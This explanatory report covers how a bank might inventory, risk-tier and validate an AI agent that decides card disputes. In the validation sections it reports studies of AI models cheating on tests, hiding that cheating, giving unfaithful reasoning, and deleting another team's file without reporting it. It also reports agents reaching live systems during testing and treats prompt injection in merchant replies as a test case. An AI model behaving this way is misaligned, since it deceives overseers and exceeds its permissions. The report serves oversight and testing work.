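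### The card-dispute agent and its errors

The hypothetical bank's agent handles 2,000 credit-card claims a day. They average $120, so customers dispute about $240,000 a day. In each run the agent reads the claim, retrieves the transactions, asks for documents if it needs them, and then grants a credit of up to $500 or refuses the claim. The credit limit alone would not stop the agent from refusing a $3,000 claim, so the bank sends every claim above $500 to a disputes specialist.

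The bank also has to decide, before any testing, which errors it will count as serious. An ordinary error costs somebody time or a little money, and staff can put it right. The agent might ask for a receipt that the customer has already sent, or credit $40 for a purchase she did make. The bank counts an error as serious if the agent:

- refuses a valid claim of any size;
- credits more than $500, or credits the wrong account;
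- shows one customer's data to someone else;
- lets a claim pass a legal deadline.

Refusing a valid $9 claim is a serious error because Regulation Z's procedure for billing errors has no minimum amount, and a customer who gives up after a refusal never appears in the bank's complaint figures. By contrast, a wrong credit within the limit costs the bank at most $500, and the bank can find it in its own books. If the agent wrongly refused one claim in every 1,000 it handled, that would affect two customers a day, or about 730 a year.

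A single wrong credit is an ordinary error, but hundreds with the same cause are more serious. At $500 each, 2,000 credits would cost $1 million in a day without any of them breaking the limit. The bank therefore suspends the agent if the daily total passes a set threshold.

### The inventory entry

Most of the fields come from the OCC's list of what a bank may, but need not, document. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank's inventory may also link these fields to ownership, provenance, autonomy, monitoring and continuity arrangements. The table shows the main fields for the dispute agent, and its last column lists what can change while the agent is in use, even if nobody updates the entry.

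| Field | Entry for the card-dispute agent | What can change during use |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide consumer credit-card disputes of up to $500 | An edit to the instructions can change the job |
| Forbidden uses | Claims above $500, business cards, chargebacks, changes to addresses or credit limits | An edit can also remove a prohibition |
| Owner | Head of card disputes | The owner may leave |
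| Who may start a run | Claims intake system and disputes specialists; no other agent | Another system may gain access |
| Data | The claim, the customer's documents and transactions, merchant directory | New content in every run, some of it from outsiders |
| Tools | Claim file, transaction lookup, fraud score, merchant directory, document request, credit, refusal | Nothing for this agent, though some agents can add tools as they run |
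| Actions | Ask for documents, credit up to $500, refuse with reasons, pass to a specialist | Order and combination, in every run |
| Base-model version | Provider, exact version, date of the bank's last tests | The provider may update the model |
| Fallback | Disputes specialists take over the queue | Staff numbers and skills |
| Conditions for human review | Claim above $500, or documents that contradict the bank's records | How often these cases arise |
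| Conditions for suspension | Any credit above $500, any disclosure to the wrong person, more than $250,000 of credits in a day, or a base model or instructions that do not match the entry | The daily total |

Each entry needs a separate field for forbidden uses, because listing only permitted uses leaves the rest to interpretation. Prohibitions matter as much as permissions in Hsu and colleagues' two worked examples, a coding agent and an agent that sorts money-laundering alerts. The alert agent may recommend what to do with a case but may not close it, freeze an account or contact the customer.

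The fallback is harder to maintain than to document. If a specialist needs fifteen minutes per claim, 2,000 claims a day take 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour days. A bank that has kept only 20 specialists can clear 640 claims a day, so its backlog grows by 1,360 daily. Regulation Z's deadlines allow for a short outage, but after a few weeks the bank would struggle to meet them.

An entry's reliability also depends on the source of each field. Hsu and colleagues would mark every field according to whether the bank measured it, checked it against the running system, took it from a document, relied on a named owner's word, or has no evidence for it. If policy allows the dispute agent only to read customer profiles but its login can also edit them, the entry should show the conflict, because an attacker could use the login's full permissions regardless of the policy.

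### Keeping the entry true while the agent runs

A credit scoring model's inputs and outputs stay as the bank registered them until someone changes the model. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) argue that an agent's purpose, inputs, outputs and validation status can all shift between reviews. They propose an inventory that controls agents as well as describing them. Software scans each agent's configuration and stores a hash of its instructions, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. For the riskiest agents, the software checks the instructions in use against the stored hash at every run and suspends the agent if they don't match. Agents not listed in the inventory as validated cannot run.

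This would catch a manager quietly adding "be stricter with repeat claimants" to the dispute agent's instructions, but not hidden instructions in a merchant's reply, because the reply is data and doesn't change the hash.

The same inventory records which agents depend on which others. When an agent fails validation, the system blocks every agent that uses its output, directly or through another agent. In a simulation with 17 agents, one failure blocked the six that depended on it and left ten running. This result follows from the rule, so it confirms only that the code works. It isn't evidence about real banks, where people may not have declared every dependency. Blocking can also create more manual work. If the bank applied the rule to the fraud score that its dispute agent consults, a failed validation of the score would send all 2,000 daily claims to the specialists.

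### Agent Reliability Profiles

Hsu and colleagues want firms to describe their agents in a standard form, so that an examiner or a business partner can compare them. The form, an Agent Reliability Profile, makes a claim that a test can disprove: the agent works reliably at a stated degree of autonomy, in a stated setting, for stated actions, under stated controls. For a deployment D they write the scope as

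S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is the degree of autonomy, O the setting, A⁺ and A⁻ the permitted and prohibited actions, and C the controls. The Profile adds the evidence, the minimum results, the conditions under which the claim lapses, and the signatures of those who stand behind it.

Autonomy has five grades. At T0 the agent only reads or suggests, and at T1 a person triggers each action. At T2 the agent carries out a multi-step task, but a person approves every material action. At T3 the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure or meets a defined hazard. At T4 the agent works without real-time approval, within limits that software enforces, and falls back to a tested safe state if it cannot continue. The twelve classes of action run roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest. For example, A1 is reading, A6 is closing a case, A7 is writing to a customer,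 A8 is a bounded transaction such as blocking a card, and A9 is moving funds.

The dispute agent is a fair test of the scheme, which lists dispute resolution among its 52 use cases. The agent passes difficult claims to a specialist, which suggests T3. It also pays and refuses claims without approval, within a hard limit of $500, which suggests T4. T3 probably fits better, because the fallback is for a person to take over when the agent can't continue. Another bank could reasonably choose T4 and then test a safe state instead of the handover to staff. Hsu and colleagues list consistent classification among their open questions, and their first planned trial will test whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words.

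A bigger problem is that the action-class scale places refusing a claim (A6 and A7) below crediting an account (A8 or A9), although for this bank a wrongful refusal is a serious error and a small wrong credit is not. A Profile can also record customer impact and the cost of failure, and a careful bank would record them. But an examiner who sorts a hundred agents by action class would still look first at the agents that credit accounts.

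Other parts of the design would improve most banks' records. A Profile is at Level 1 if it only compiles the bank's documents and settings, Level 2 if the bank has tested the agent in its own environment, and Level 3 if a qualified outsider has run the tests. Autonomy, setting, actions and controls each get their own level, and the Profile's overall level is the lowest of the four. If an outsider had verified the dispute agent's controls but the bank had only asserted its list of actions, the Profile would be at Level 1. Failing any one minimum condition, such as the rule that the alert agent must not invent facts, blocks the Profile however good the average result. The Profiles in both worked examples expire after a month, or sooner if something material changes.

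A Profile can't replace the inventory entry, because it doesn't cover consumer compliance, fairness, explainability, data governance or the adequacy of cybersecurity. The dispute agent's Profile, for example, wouldn't show whether its refusals satisfy Regulation Z. Hsu and colleagues also haven't reported results from any real deployment, so the cost of producing a Profile and how well it predicts incidents are unknown.

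### What goes into a risk tier

A bank places a use case in a risk tier, which sets how strict the controls are. Morrison Foerster lists the factors the OCC says a bank could consider. The right-hand column applies them to the dispute agent.

| Factor | Card-dispute agent |
|---|---|
| Consequence of the decision | A customer may lose money she is owed |
| Reversibility | Staff can reverse a refusal if they learn of it; the bank recovers only some wrong credits |
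| Customer and financial impact | 2,000 customers and $240,000 a day |
| Autonomy | No approval for claims of up to $500 |
| Sensitivity of data | Card transactions and personal documents |
| Explainability | The agent gives reasons, which may not be what produced the result |
| Provenance | Base model from an outside provider |
| Scope of permissions | Can post credits and close claims |
| Interdependence | Relies on the fraud score and merchant directory |

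The list leaves out technical sophistication, which fits the OCC's view that a simple agent able to start transactions can be riskier than an advanced model that only writes drafts. Hsu and colleagues say that, judged by actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is a lower risk than an assistant that prepares a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. Sensitive data can narrow the difference, since a read-only agent may still see thousands of customers' records.

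The OCC assigns no weights to the factors in this list, so two banks could agree on every row of the table and still choose different tiers.

### A scoring formula

Narayanan and Nagaraj supply weights. Their score is

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × 𝒯

where I is impact from 1 to 10, A is autonomy from 1 to 5, and 𝒯 is a score for the agent's tools, capped at 20. A tool that reads internal data adds 0.5 and one that reads an external source adds 1. Tools that write add 2.5 if their effects are reversible and 5 if they are not. The maximum is 38. A score of 28.5 or more puts the agent in the strictest of three tiers, and a score below 15.2 puts it in the lightest.

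The dispute agent has three internal reading tools (1.5 points in total), one external reading tool (1), a reversible document request (2.5), and two tools, credit and refusal, that a cautious bank would treat as irreversible (10 in total). Its tool score is therefore 15. Staff see the exceptions but not the routine cases, so its autonomy score is 4. Impact is a matter of judgement. The paper gives 5 to recommendations that an influential decision-maker uses and 10 to direct control of a trading or credit-decision system, so 7 seems reasonable. The overall score is then 0.6 × (4 × 7) + 0.4 × 15 = 22.8, which is in the middle tier. Any impact score from 4 to 9 would give the same tier.

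The formula does much worse on an agent that needs approval for every action. Autonomy is then 1, and even with the maximum impact and tool score the total is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14. The agent therefore always falls in the lightest tier, where the paper requires only a check on the distribution of its outputs. An assistant that prepares $50 million wire transfers for one-click approval would get the same check as one that looks up reference data. A bank could avoid this by rating the use case as if the agent acted without approval, and lowering the rating only once it has evidence that reviewers catch errors.

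The tool score is also flawed, because forty tools that read internal data score 20, the same as four that make irreversible payments. The cap is meant to stop a long list of harmless tools from pushing an agent into a stricter tier, and such tools can't do so on their own. The formula also has no separate term for volume, so an agent that decides 20 claims a day scores the same as one that decides 2,000, unless somebody remembers to raise the impact rating.

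### Expected harm, borrowed from credit risk

Volume is easier to add to the formula that Nagaraj and Lee adapt from credit losses, because it estimates the harm from one run, which a bank can multiply by the number of runs a day. (Nagaraj co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent support for each other.) The formula's three parts correspond to those of an expected loan loss:

| Credit risk | Agent | Definition |
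|---|---|---|
| Probability of default | Probability of a harmful action | 1 − (1 − h)^T, for a chance h at each of T steps |
| Loss given default | Severity | Size of the harm × (1 − share undone) |
| Exposure at default | Reach | Accounts, records or dollars that the action can affect |

In the earlier example of the invented bank, 1.2% of runs go wrong and the bank undoes 40% of the harm, so an average wrong credit of $120 leaves a loss of $72. Each wrong credit affects one account, so the expected loss is about 86 cents per claim, or about $1,700 a day for 2,000 claims.

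That figure describes ordinary days, and taken alone it would support a low tier. But suppose a fraudster finds wording that reliably produces a $500 credit and sells it to others, who use it on 200 claims before anyone notices. If the bank recovers nothing, it loses $100,000, nearly 60 times the daily average. The attack increases the likelihood of a harmful action, the loss and the reach at the same time.

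Nagaraj and Lee simulated this effect with 500,000 sessions of a customer-service agent, 3% of them under attack. In the attacked sessions, the chance of a harmful financial action at each step rose from 0.4% to 18%, the share of harm reversed fell from 85% to 25%, and the reach grew 2.5 times. Multiplying the separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the true average was $1,775. Attacks accounted for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions. Nagaraj and Lee chose these inputs for illustration, so the ratio between the two loss figures could be much larger or smaller at another bank. The underestimate itself is more dependable, because it results from the chance of harm, the share not reversed and the reach rising together.

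An agent's reach also depends on permissions it doesn't normally use, because an attacker could use them. Banks similarly count part of a customer's undrawn credit line as exposure, because borrowers tend to draw on it before they default. If the dispute agent's login can change postal addresses, the bank should count that permission when it rates the use case, even if no run has ever used it.

Nagaraj and Lee refuse to add different kinds of harm together, because there is no defensible way to convert a leaked record or a compliance breach into dollars. A bank that follows their approach has to rate wrong credits, wrongful refusals and leaked data separately, since an average could hide the worst of the three.

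### The dispute agent's tier

The invented bank assigns each use case to a low, medium or high risk tier. It rates each kind of harm separately, without taking any human approval into account, and gives the use case the highest of those ratings. A use case is high risk if the agent has the power to commit a serious error and one fault could repeat that error across many customers.

Wrong credits alone would put the dispute agent in the medium tier, because each credit is small and a high daily total triggers a suspension. Wrongful refusals raise it to the high tier, because the agent could misread one merchant's records and refuse hundreds of valid claims overnight, and the bank might hear from only some of those customers.

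The bank could lower the tier by changing what the agent can do. If the agent could grant credits but had to pass every other claim to a specialist, and each run could open only one customer's records, most of the reasons for the high tier would no longer apply. Requiring a reviewer to approve each refusal would not lower the tier, because the agent would still prepare the refusals and the bank would rely on the reviewer to notice the wrong ones.

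## What to validate before an agent is used

The invented bank's dispute agent is in the high tier, so the bank has to validate it as thoroughly as any system it runs. Neither the agent's builders nor the head of card disputes, who benefits if the agent cuts her costs, should decide whether it passes.

Validators first write down which findings would stop the launch. Hsu and colleagues recommend setting minimum acceptable results before running any tests. A team that has already seen a 3% error rate can easily persuade itself that 3% is acceptable.

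| Work | Question about the dispute agent | Finding that would stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | Does the job need an agent, and does each tool have a purpose? | A login that can edit customer profiles |
| Component tests | Does each lookup, calculation and tool work on its own? | A repeated request pays the same credit twice |
| Whole-run tests | Does the agent reach the right result by a permitted route? | One credit above $500, one disclosure to the wrong person, or too many wrongful refusals |
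| Stated reasons | Does the refusal letter give the real reason? | Refusals continue when the stated reason no longer applies |
| Customer groups | Do valid claims succeed equally often in different groups? | A gap that the bank cannot justify |

The bank needs to set a maximum rate of wrongful refusals, because no finite number of tests can prove that they never happen. That rate also determines how many test runs the bank needs.

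### Reviewing the design

A validator can question the choices an agent's builders made, even though the agent has no formula to examine. The biggest choice is whether to use an agent at all. If a shop charges a card twice for the same amount within a minute, a fixed rule can find the duplicate and credit it, with the same result every time. An agent is worth the extra risk only for claims that require some reading and judgement, such as a dispute over a cancelled hotel booking.

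The Federal Reserve's April guidance suggests that benchmarking a model against other models can be more practical than evaluating its theory. The guidance excludes agents, but the method suits them. The bank can give the same past claims to the agent, a set of fixed rules and its own specialists, then compare the results to see how much the agent adds.

The validator then looks at how the builders divided the work between the base model and ordinary code. A language model can get a date or a sum right in a hundred runs and wrong in the next, so code should calculate the credit, count the days to each legal deadline and enforce the $500 limit. That leaves the base model to read the claim, decide what to look up and weigh the evidence.

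The validator should read the agent's instructions closely, because they may conflict. Suppose one instruction is to refuse any claim that the bank's records contradict, and another is to send contradictory documents to a specialist. If a customer's receipt disagrees with the bank's records, both instructions apply, and the agent may follow either. The validator also checks whether the agent is missing information it needs. If the merchant directory omits the names under which shops trade, the agent will treat many ordinary purchases as suspicious, and better instructions won't help.

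### Testing the parts

Testing each component separately shows where a failure starts. To test retrieval, specialists mark the relevant transactions in a set of past claims, and the validator measures how often the search finds all of them. If the search misses a refund that the merchant has already sent, the agent will credit the customer a second time, and the search failure will look like poor judgement.

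Calculations are easier to test because each has one right answer. If a customer disputes $180 and the merchant has already returned $45, the remaining credit is $135. The validator adds test cases with foreign currencies, partial refunds and charges split over several months.

The validator should test how tools fail as well as how they work. Suppose the credit tool posts $180 but the connection drops before it confirms. The agent may reasonably try again, and the customer then receives $360. The validator tests for this by dropping the connection on purpose. The fix belongs in the tool, which should recognise the claim number and ignore the second request.

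A system may fail even if every part passes validation, because small risks at each step build up over a run. Permissions can also combine badly. Hsu and colleagues describe a system in which one agent retrieves data, another builds a transaction and a third submits it, so together they can do something none could do alone. The validator has to test such a system as a unit.

### Judging the route as well as the result

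In a whole-run test, the agent works through a complete claim from start to finish, and the validator examines both the outcome and the run record. Suppose the agent correctly credits $180, but first opens other customers' files, which it has no permission to read, to see whether they had complained about the same merchant. A test that checked only the credit would pass this run.

Test results alone can overstate what a model can do. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security firm Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 run records. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so counting only passes would have overstated their ability by nearly 60%. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and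 others read the answer from files in the test system.

Earlier audits found much less. When NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed run records from a similar set of exercises, it identified three cases in which GPT-5 had found a solution online and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. The later models, the looser access or the closer audit could each explain some of the difference, so a bank can't assume from an old audit that the rate is low.

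Kouremetis also tested stricter instructions. The harshest version, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more under a stricter prompt. It is therefore worth instructing the dispute agent not to open other customers' files, but the validator should check for a tool that blocks access to them.

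The validator should write conditions that every acceptable run must meet rather than require one sequence of steps, because an agent may sensibly check the merchant and the transaction in either order. The agent must look up the disputed transaction before it refuses a claim, must stay within one customer's records, and must not ask for a document that is already on file. The validator then compares the final state of the test accounts with what the agent reported. An agent that writes "we have credited your account" without posting the credit has failed, even if the letter is well written.

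Hsu and colleagues would count attempted and blocked actions separately from completed ones. If the agent requests a $700 credit and code blocks it, no customer or account is harmed. The attempt still belongs in the validation report because it shows that the bank is relying entirely on the block.

### Building the test cases

Past claims are the obvious source of test cases, but specialists decided some of them wrongly, and the records don't show the error when a customer accepted a wrongful refusal. Two specialists should decide each test claim again without seeing the original decision or each other's, and a third should settle any disagreement. If experienced staff still can't agree, the claim has no single right answer, and the agent may be right to pass it to a person.

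Old files can also reveal the answer. A note added three weeks after the decision, such as "merchant admits error", would give the agent information the specialist didn't have. The validator must restore each file to its state on the day of the decision. She also withholds some claims from the builders, who will otherwise adjust the agent's instructions until those particular cases pass.

Past files contain few of the situations that worry banks most, so validators have to construct test cases for the rest. The types of cases below follow Hsu and colleagues' advice on coverage.

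| Kind of case | Example | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | A customer doesn't recognise a shop's trading name | Explain the charge and give reasons |
| Near a limit | A valid claim for $500, then one for $501 | Credit the first and pass on the second |
| Outside the job | A customer also asks for a higher credit limit | Decline that request and finish the dispute |
| Missing or old data | The merchant directory is offline | Wait or pass the claim on, but don't guess |
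| Conflicting evidence | The receipt and the bank's records show different amounts | Pass the claim to a specialist |
| Hostile input | A merchant's reply contains hidden instructions | Treat the reply as evidence only |
| Tool failure | The connection drops during a credit | Check whether the credit went through before trying again |
| Late handover | No specialist responds before the deadline approaches | Alert someone else and keep the claim open |

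Tests should include a larger share of rare cases than the agent will see in use, but the average error rate in the tests will then differ from the rate in use. Suppose the agent gets 10% of foreign-currency claims wrong and 1% of the others. If half the test cases involve foreign currency, the average error rate in the tests is 5.5%. If only 4% of real claims involve foreign currency, the expected rate in use is 0.04 × 10% + 0.96 × 1%, or about 1.4%. The bank needs the 1.4% rate to estimate total harm, but it should also report the 10% rate because customers who travel are more likely to be affected by errors.

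Test cases also have to look real. Anthropic warns that a model may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation. If a bank protects privacy by renaming every customer "Test Customer", the agent can easily tell that it is being tested. Invented but plausible names, addresses and merchants protect privacy without giving the agent that clue. Some clues will remain, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than the same behaviour on live claims.

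### Grading the runs

Ordinary code should assign any grade that depends only on a fact it can check, such as the amount of a credit, the account that received it, the order of the tool calls or the date of the reply. These checks cost almost nothing to run and give the same grade every time, so the bank can apply them to every run. They cover most of the dispute agent's serious errors, provided specialists have already decided which claims are valid.

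People need to judge questions such as whether the agent investigated a claim reasonably or whether a customer could understand the letter. These graders need written criteria, and two of them should grade at least some of the same runs separately. If one grader accepts 90% of the letters and another accepts 60% of the same letters, the bank has to fix its criteria before it can use either figure.

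A second language model can grade thousands of letters overnight. It is useful for sorting, but the bank has to compare its grades with people's on a sample and correct for its errors. If the grader runs on the same base model as the agent, both may make the same mistakes, such as accepting a confident explanation with no evidence behind it. The grader also reads the agent's output, so text that misleads the agent might mislead the grader too. Hsu and colleagues advise testing graders against manipulation and investigating unusual successes, since an agent that suddenly passes every difficult case may be exploiting a flaw in the test.

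### Whether the stated reason is the real one

When a US lender refuses credit, Regulation B requires it to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. The official commentary adds that these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The dispute agent decides claims about charges, not applications for credit, so it falls under Regulation Z's separate duty to explain. If the invented bank built a second agent to decide card applications, Regulation B would apply to that agent.

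With a traditional credit score, a lender can explain a refusal fairly easily by calculating how many points the applicant lost on each factor. When an agent writes "your income is too low for this card", it produces that sentence the same way it produces any other text, so the sentence can be true of the applicant without describing what caused the refusal.

Evidence from other tasks gives lenders little reason to trust an agent's explanations without testing them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 only 39%.

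The problem persists in newer models. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of five of them on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). CyberScoop quotes the institute's finding that the models often did not reason about cheating in their chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers, so reading that text is no substitute for testing. Hiding a broken rule is different from misstating why a loan was refused, so the rates in these tests can't be assumed to apply to lending agents. In both cases, though, a model's account of its own behaviour can leave out what mattered.

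A validator can test the lending agent's explanations by changing one fact at a time. Suppose an applicant earns $38,000 and had a five-month gap in employment. The agent refuses her a loan in 90 of 100 runs, and its letters give her income as the reason.

| Version of the application | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 90 |
| Income raised to $60,000 | 88 |
| Employment gap removed, original income | 20 |

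Here the gap caused the refusals and the letters were wrong. When two facts are each enough for a refusal, removing only one does not change the decision, so the validator has to remove both together. She also has to keep the altered application plausible, because an income of $60,000 beside payslips for $38,000 would instead test how the agent handles contradictions.

In the safer design, a conventional score or a set of fixed rules, rather than the base model, decides the application and produces the reasons. The agent only collects documents and writes the letter, which the validator can then compare with the recorded reasons. The bank loses some flexibility on unusual applications, but it could send those to a loan officer. That loss is probably worth accepting when the law requires accurate reasons for the decision.

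### Agents that discriminate together

Every applicant can receive an accurate explanation while the overall pattern of decisions is unfair. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) simulates a lender that approves one group far less often even though each of its components passes its own fairness check. The three researchers work at Santander's AI laboratory but write in a personal capacity.

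The simulation has 200 components that assess credit applicants from two groups. The groups are equally creditworthy, but one has thin credit files, so the components estimate its creditworthiness less precisely. The error has a spread of 0.65 for the thin-file group and 0.30 for the other. Each component uses a cautious score of the form

score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty + random error

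where λ sets how heavily it penalises uncertainty. An applicant with an estimate of 0.5 illustrates the effect. Ignoring the random error, if λ is 0.3 she scores 0.41 with a full file and about 0.31 with a thin one. If λ rises to 1, the scores become 0.20 and −0.15. The fairness check asks only whether a component treats applicants with the same score alike, and every component does.

All the components respond to the same signal about losses on the lender's loans and become more cautious over 400 steps. Across 20 repetitions, the average gap in approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, with no violations of the individual check. When de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues added a monitor that tracked the gap across all components and intervened when it passed 5 points, the gap stayed at 5.2.

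The experiment shows somewhat less than the paper's title suggests. The components are formulas, not language models, and they don't communicate or plan. Any one of them alone would disadvantage thin-file applicants, because the penalty is in its score. The fairness check misses this because it never compares the groups. Coupling matters because the shared signal pushes every component the same way, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out. Even that growth was built in, since the average adjustment to λ was positive. The successful monitor relied on perfect knowledge of the gap, which no lender has. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues present the result as an illustration of a mechanism, not as an estimate of real lending.

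The mechanism is still worth testing for. The invented bank's dispute agent consults a fraud score, and its lending agent might use the same one. If that score is less reliable for recent immigrants because their records are short, both agents could follow their instructions and still treat these customers worse. The validators should compare outcomes for the same kinds of customer across every system that uses the score. For disputes, they would compare how often the agent refuses claims that specialists judged valid, for customers with short records and for those with long ones.

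Comparisons by race or ethnicity are harder because US lenders generally may not ask card applicants for that information and have to estimate it. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues treat unequal effects as a risk under US fair-lending law, but in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to end liability for unintended effects under Regulation B. Whatever happens to the rule, a bank loses good customers when it refuses creditworthy people.

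### Choosing a base model

Public tests can help a bank decide which base models are worth validating. On 1 December 2026, the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of cheating. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

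| Base model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A dispute agent measured by the number of open claims could cheat by asking customers for documents they have already sent, because a claim that is waiting for the customer no longer counts as open. The bank would need much stronger evidence from its own tests before using a base model that takes such shortcuts in half of Gray Swan's runs than before using one that takes them in 1%.

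The rates can't predict how often this would happen at the bank. A rate of 0.8% would mean 16 cases of cheating in 2,000 claims a day, but disputes present different opportunities to cheat from those in Gray Swan's scenarios, and the bank's tools may block some of them. Small differences between rates also mean little, since Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself under a conflict-of-interest policy.

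The bank should look up the exact version it plans to use, because models from the same developer can differ widely. Cheating rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The bank should also look at more than one test. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the most resistant to hidden instructions (indirect prompt injection). The dispute agent reads merchants' replies all day, so this resistance may matter to the bank as much as the cheating rate. The bank should use such tables to choose two or three candidates, then run each through its own cases with the same instructions and tools.

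### Validating a model the bank cannot inspect

Providers of the leading base models do not disclose the models' parameters or training data. Banks have faced a milder version of this problem with credit models bought from vendors. The Federal Reserve's April guidance acknowledges that vendors may keep code, data and methods secret, but still calls for banks to understand a product's design, development data and performance, and to check its results.

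The bank can see everything it added to the base model, so its validators can read the instructions, inspect the tools, check the login's permissions and replay every run. They can also test the base model from the outside by varying an input and measuring how the results change. They can ask the provider for test results, known weaknesses, its policy on keeping customers' data, and a promise to give notice before changing the version.

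Tests can't show what was in the model's training data or rule out a weakness that no test triggered. Good results from the provider can't fill that gap either, because the provider tested the model without the bank's tools and customers. Hsu and colleagues accept that such results can reduce what a bank has to demonstrate, but not replace a test of the agent as the bank has set it up.

A model with published parameters solves part of the problem, because the bank can run it on its own computers and be sure that nobody changes it. But reading billions of parameters doesn't tell a validator why the agent refused a claim, so the validator still needs the same outside tests. Such models may also behave worse. Faisal reports that the four in Gray Swan's cheating test scored between 16.6% and 44.1%.

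If gaps remain in the evidence, the validators can approve the agent for a narrower job. For example, if they can't get enough evidence on foreign-currency claims, the agent can start without handling those claims. For conventional models that a bank urgently needs before validation is complete, the April guidance similarly suggests telling users about the limitations and restricting use or monitoring more closely.

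### Isolating the tests

Whole-run tests are risky in themselves, because they must look real to the agent and give it tools that respond. In 2026, agents under test reached live systems outside their tests, in cases such as those reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A bank that tests its dispute agent with working payment credentials could send real money or write to real customers, even without an attack.

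The test environment itself must isolate the agent; instructions to the agent are not enough. The test agent should have its own accounts, a copy of the ledger with invented money, and an e-mail tool that stores messages instead of sending them. Its passwords should not work on any live system. If the provider hosts the base model, the test environment needs one outside connection to reach it, and the network should block every other destination. The correct answers should be kept on a separate system, because some of the models Kouremetis tested went looking for them. Before the first run, the bank's security staff should try to get out of the environment using everything the agent will have.

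Strict isolation makes the tests less realistic. A copied payment system may respond instantly when the real one takes four seconds and sometimes fails, and a copied merchant directory never goes out of date. Hsu and colleagues want every result to include a description of how closely the test matched the real deployment, including its tools, data, permissions, response times and failures. For the dispute agent, the validators can record real delays and errors from the payment system and reproduce them in the copy. But they can't reproduce a fraudster who changes tactics after each refusal, so that evidence has to come from specialists playing the fraudster and, later, from limited live use.

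## How many test runs are enough

Because the dispute agent is non-deterministic, the validators have to choose how many claims to test and how many times to run each one. Hsu and colleagues call for extra runs where results vary or mistakes cost more, but they don't give a number. The number depends on the error rate the bank will accept and how sure it wants to be that the agent stays within it.

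### Running the same claim again

Validators need to run each claim more than once to tell whether an agent fails occasionally on every claim or consistently on some. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every claim, with each run independent of the others, while a second always succeeds on 90% of claims and always fails on the rest. Both would score about 90% if validators ran each claim once. But the chance of eight successes in eight runs on a randomly chosen claim is 0.9^8, or 43%, for the first agent and 90% for the second.

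Researchers measure this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task. If p is the chance of success on one task, then

pass^k = the average of p^k over all tasks

A measure with a similar name, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits programming, where automatic tests can find the version that works, but not disputes, because the bank sends the customer one decision and has no such test to pick the right one out of eight.

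Validators have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs, drawn from the completed runs, that contain only successes. If a claim passes 15 of 20 runs, 6,435 of the 125,970 possible groups of eight contain only successes, so the estimated chance of eight straight successes is 5%. Raising the pass rate to the eighth power (0.75^8) gives 10%, but that method gives too high an answer on average.

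At the invented bank, both agents would get about 200 of the day's 2,000 claims wrong, since the bank decides each claim once. Steady failures often have something in common, such as a foreign currency, so the bank can send those claims to a specialist. It can't pick out erratic failures this way, and a customer who submits the same claim twice may get two different answers. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves consistently, inconsistently or never, and validators can sort test claims the same way. Eight runs are too few for this, because a claim that the agent gets wrong 10% of the time has a 43% chance of passing all eight. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

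### Results for service and finance agents

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent repeated-run tests. Li and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, built 507 tasks in five kinds of business, including auto insurance and IT support for a digital bank's employees, and ran each task 20 times. In each run, the agent talks to a simulated user and works with tools that change a test database. It passes only if the final records are right, with nothing missing or extra.

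In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) introduced τ-Banking, a set of 97 bank customer-service tasks and the newest part of the τ-bench family. The agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents and needs 9.5 tool calls on average. In one task, described in Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a customer disputes a transaction and wants a higher credit limit, and the agent must handle the requests in the right order. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, also publishes newer results. The original τ-bench dates from 2024, and *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites its best-known result, for retail tasks.

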